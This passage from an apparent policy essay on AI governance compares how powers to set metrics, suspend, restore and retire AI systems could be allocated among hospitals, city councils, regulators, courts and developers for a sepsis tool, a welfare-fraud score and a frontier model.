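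Each extra body involved in stopping an AI system needs time to understand the evidence, and may assume that another will act. The best compromise is to separate the jobs before and after a stop but let one body order the stop alone. In a small hospital, this separation may mean only that the manager who bought a tool doesn't check its results.

### Three possible allocations

The six tests carry different weight for different systems. One reasonable allocation would be:

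| Power | Hospital sepsis tool | Welfare-fraud score | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the metrics | Health regulator defines sepsis and the main measure; hospital sets its alert threshold | City council sets the aims; public auditor chooses how to measure them | Government technical body, with outside experts reviewing its tests |
| Impose equity constraints | Hospital proposes a limit; regulator approves it | City council, after hearing welfare recipients | The regulator of each use |
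| Control release | Regulator for the product; hospital committee for its own wards | City council, by a vote that expires | National agency, with a waiting period for hosted models and prior approval for the most dangerous downloadable ones |
| Suspend | Trained person on each shift; regulator for all hospitals | Agency head or court; recipients' council until the city council votes | Developer at once; national agency for a few days, then a judge |
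| Permit return | Hospital committee locally; regulator if it ordered the stop | City council, on the auditor's evidence | National agency or judge, on an independent evaluator's evidence |
| Retire | Hospital locally; regulator if repairs fail | City council or court | Developer, or a court at the agency's request |

Knowledge matters most in deciding who should control the hospital tool. Stopping the alerts can hurt the same patients as leaving them on, and the ward staff can best judge which is worse on a given night. The regulator also needs a role because only it can compare hospitals and protect patients in all of them. Leaving everything to each hospital and its contract with the supplier is a poor choice for sepsis alerts, because a small hospital may need months to collect enough cases to detect a fault. That arrangement would be cheaper, however, and would suit a program that schedules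 appointments.

Legitimacy and independence matter most for the welfare score because applicants can't go elsewhere and the agency that runs the program also benefits from any savings. A suspension requires less evidence than it does in a hospital because caseworkers, though they may be biased too, can usually take over. The recipients' council could therefore suspend the program, much as a works council can delay a decision, until the elected city council held a final vote, say within 30 days.

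The alternative to requiring a city council's approval for welfare scoring is a complete ban. Southerland describes activists who reject approval procedures for police technology because they think oversight entrenches it, and the same argument applies to welfare scoring. A council could approve a bad program every year, and each vote would make the program look more respectable. A ban would prevent that, but it would also rule out a program that treated applicants more fairly than caseworkers do. The case for a ban becomes much stronger if careful pilots keep failing, as Amsterdam's did.

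Speed and the ability to carry out a stop matter most for the frontier model. The developer can act fastest, but the model may harm people who never dealt with the company, so a public agency also needs power over the model. The regulator of each use should be responsible for equity constraints, because a gap between groups in hiring is little evidence of one in drug doses.

The main alternative is Anthropic's draft, which would bar the government from suspending a model until a judge agreed. That would be the better arrangement if a vindictive government were the greatest danger, and Judge Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic showed that this danger is real. But if a model could do catastrophic damage within hours, a suspension that had to wait for a judge could come too late.

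A short-term agency order would limit both dangers. The company would lose only a few days to an abusive order, provided that the agency couldn't issue a second one on the same facts. The agency would also need milder measures than a full shutdown, as Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. For example, if it could disable just a model's hacking abilities, a hospital could keep using the model to write letters.
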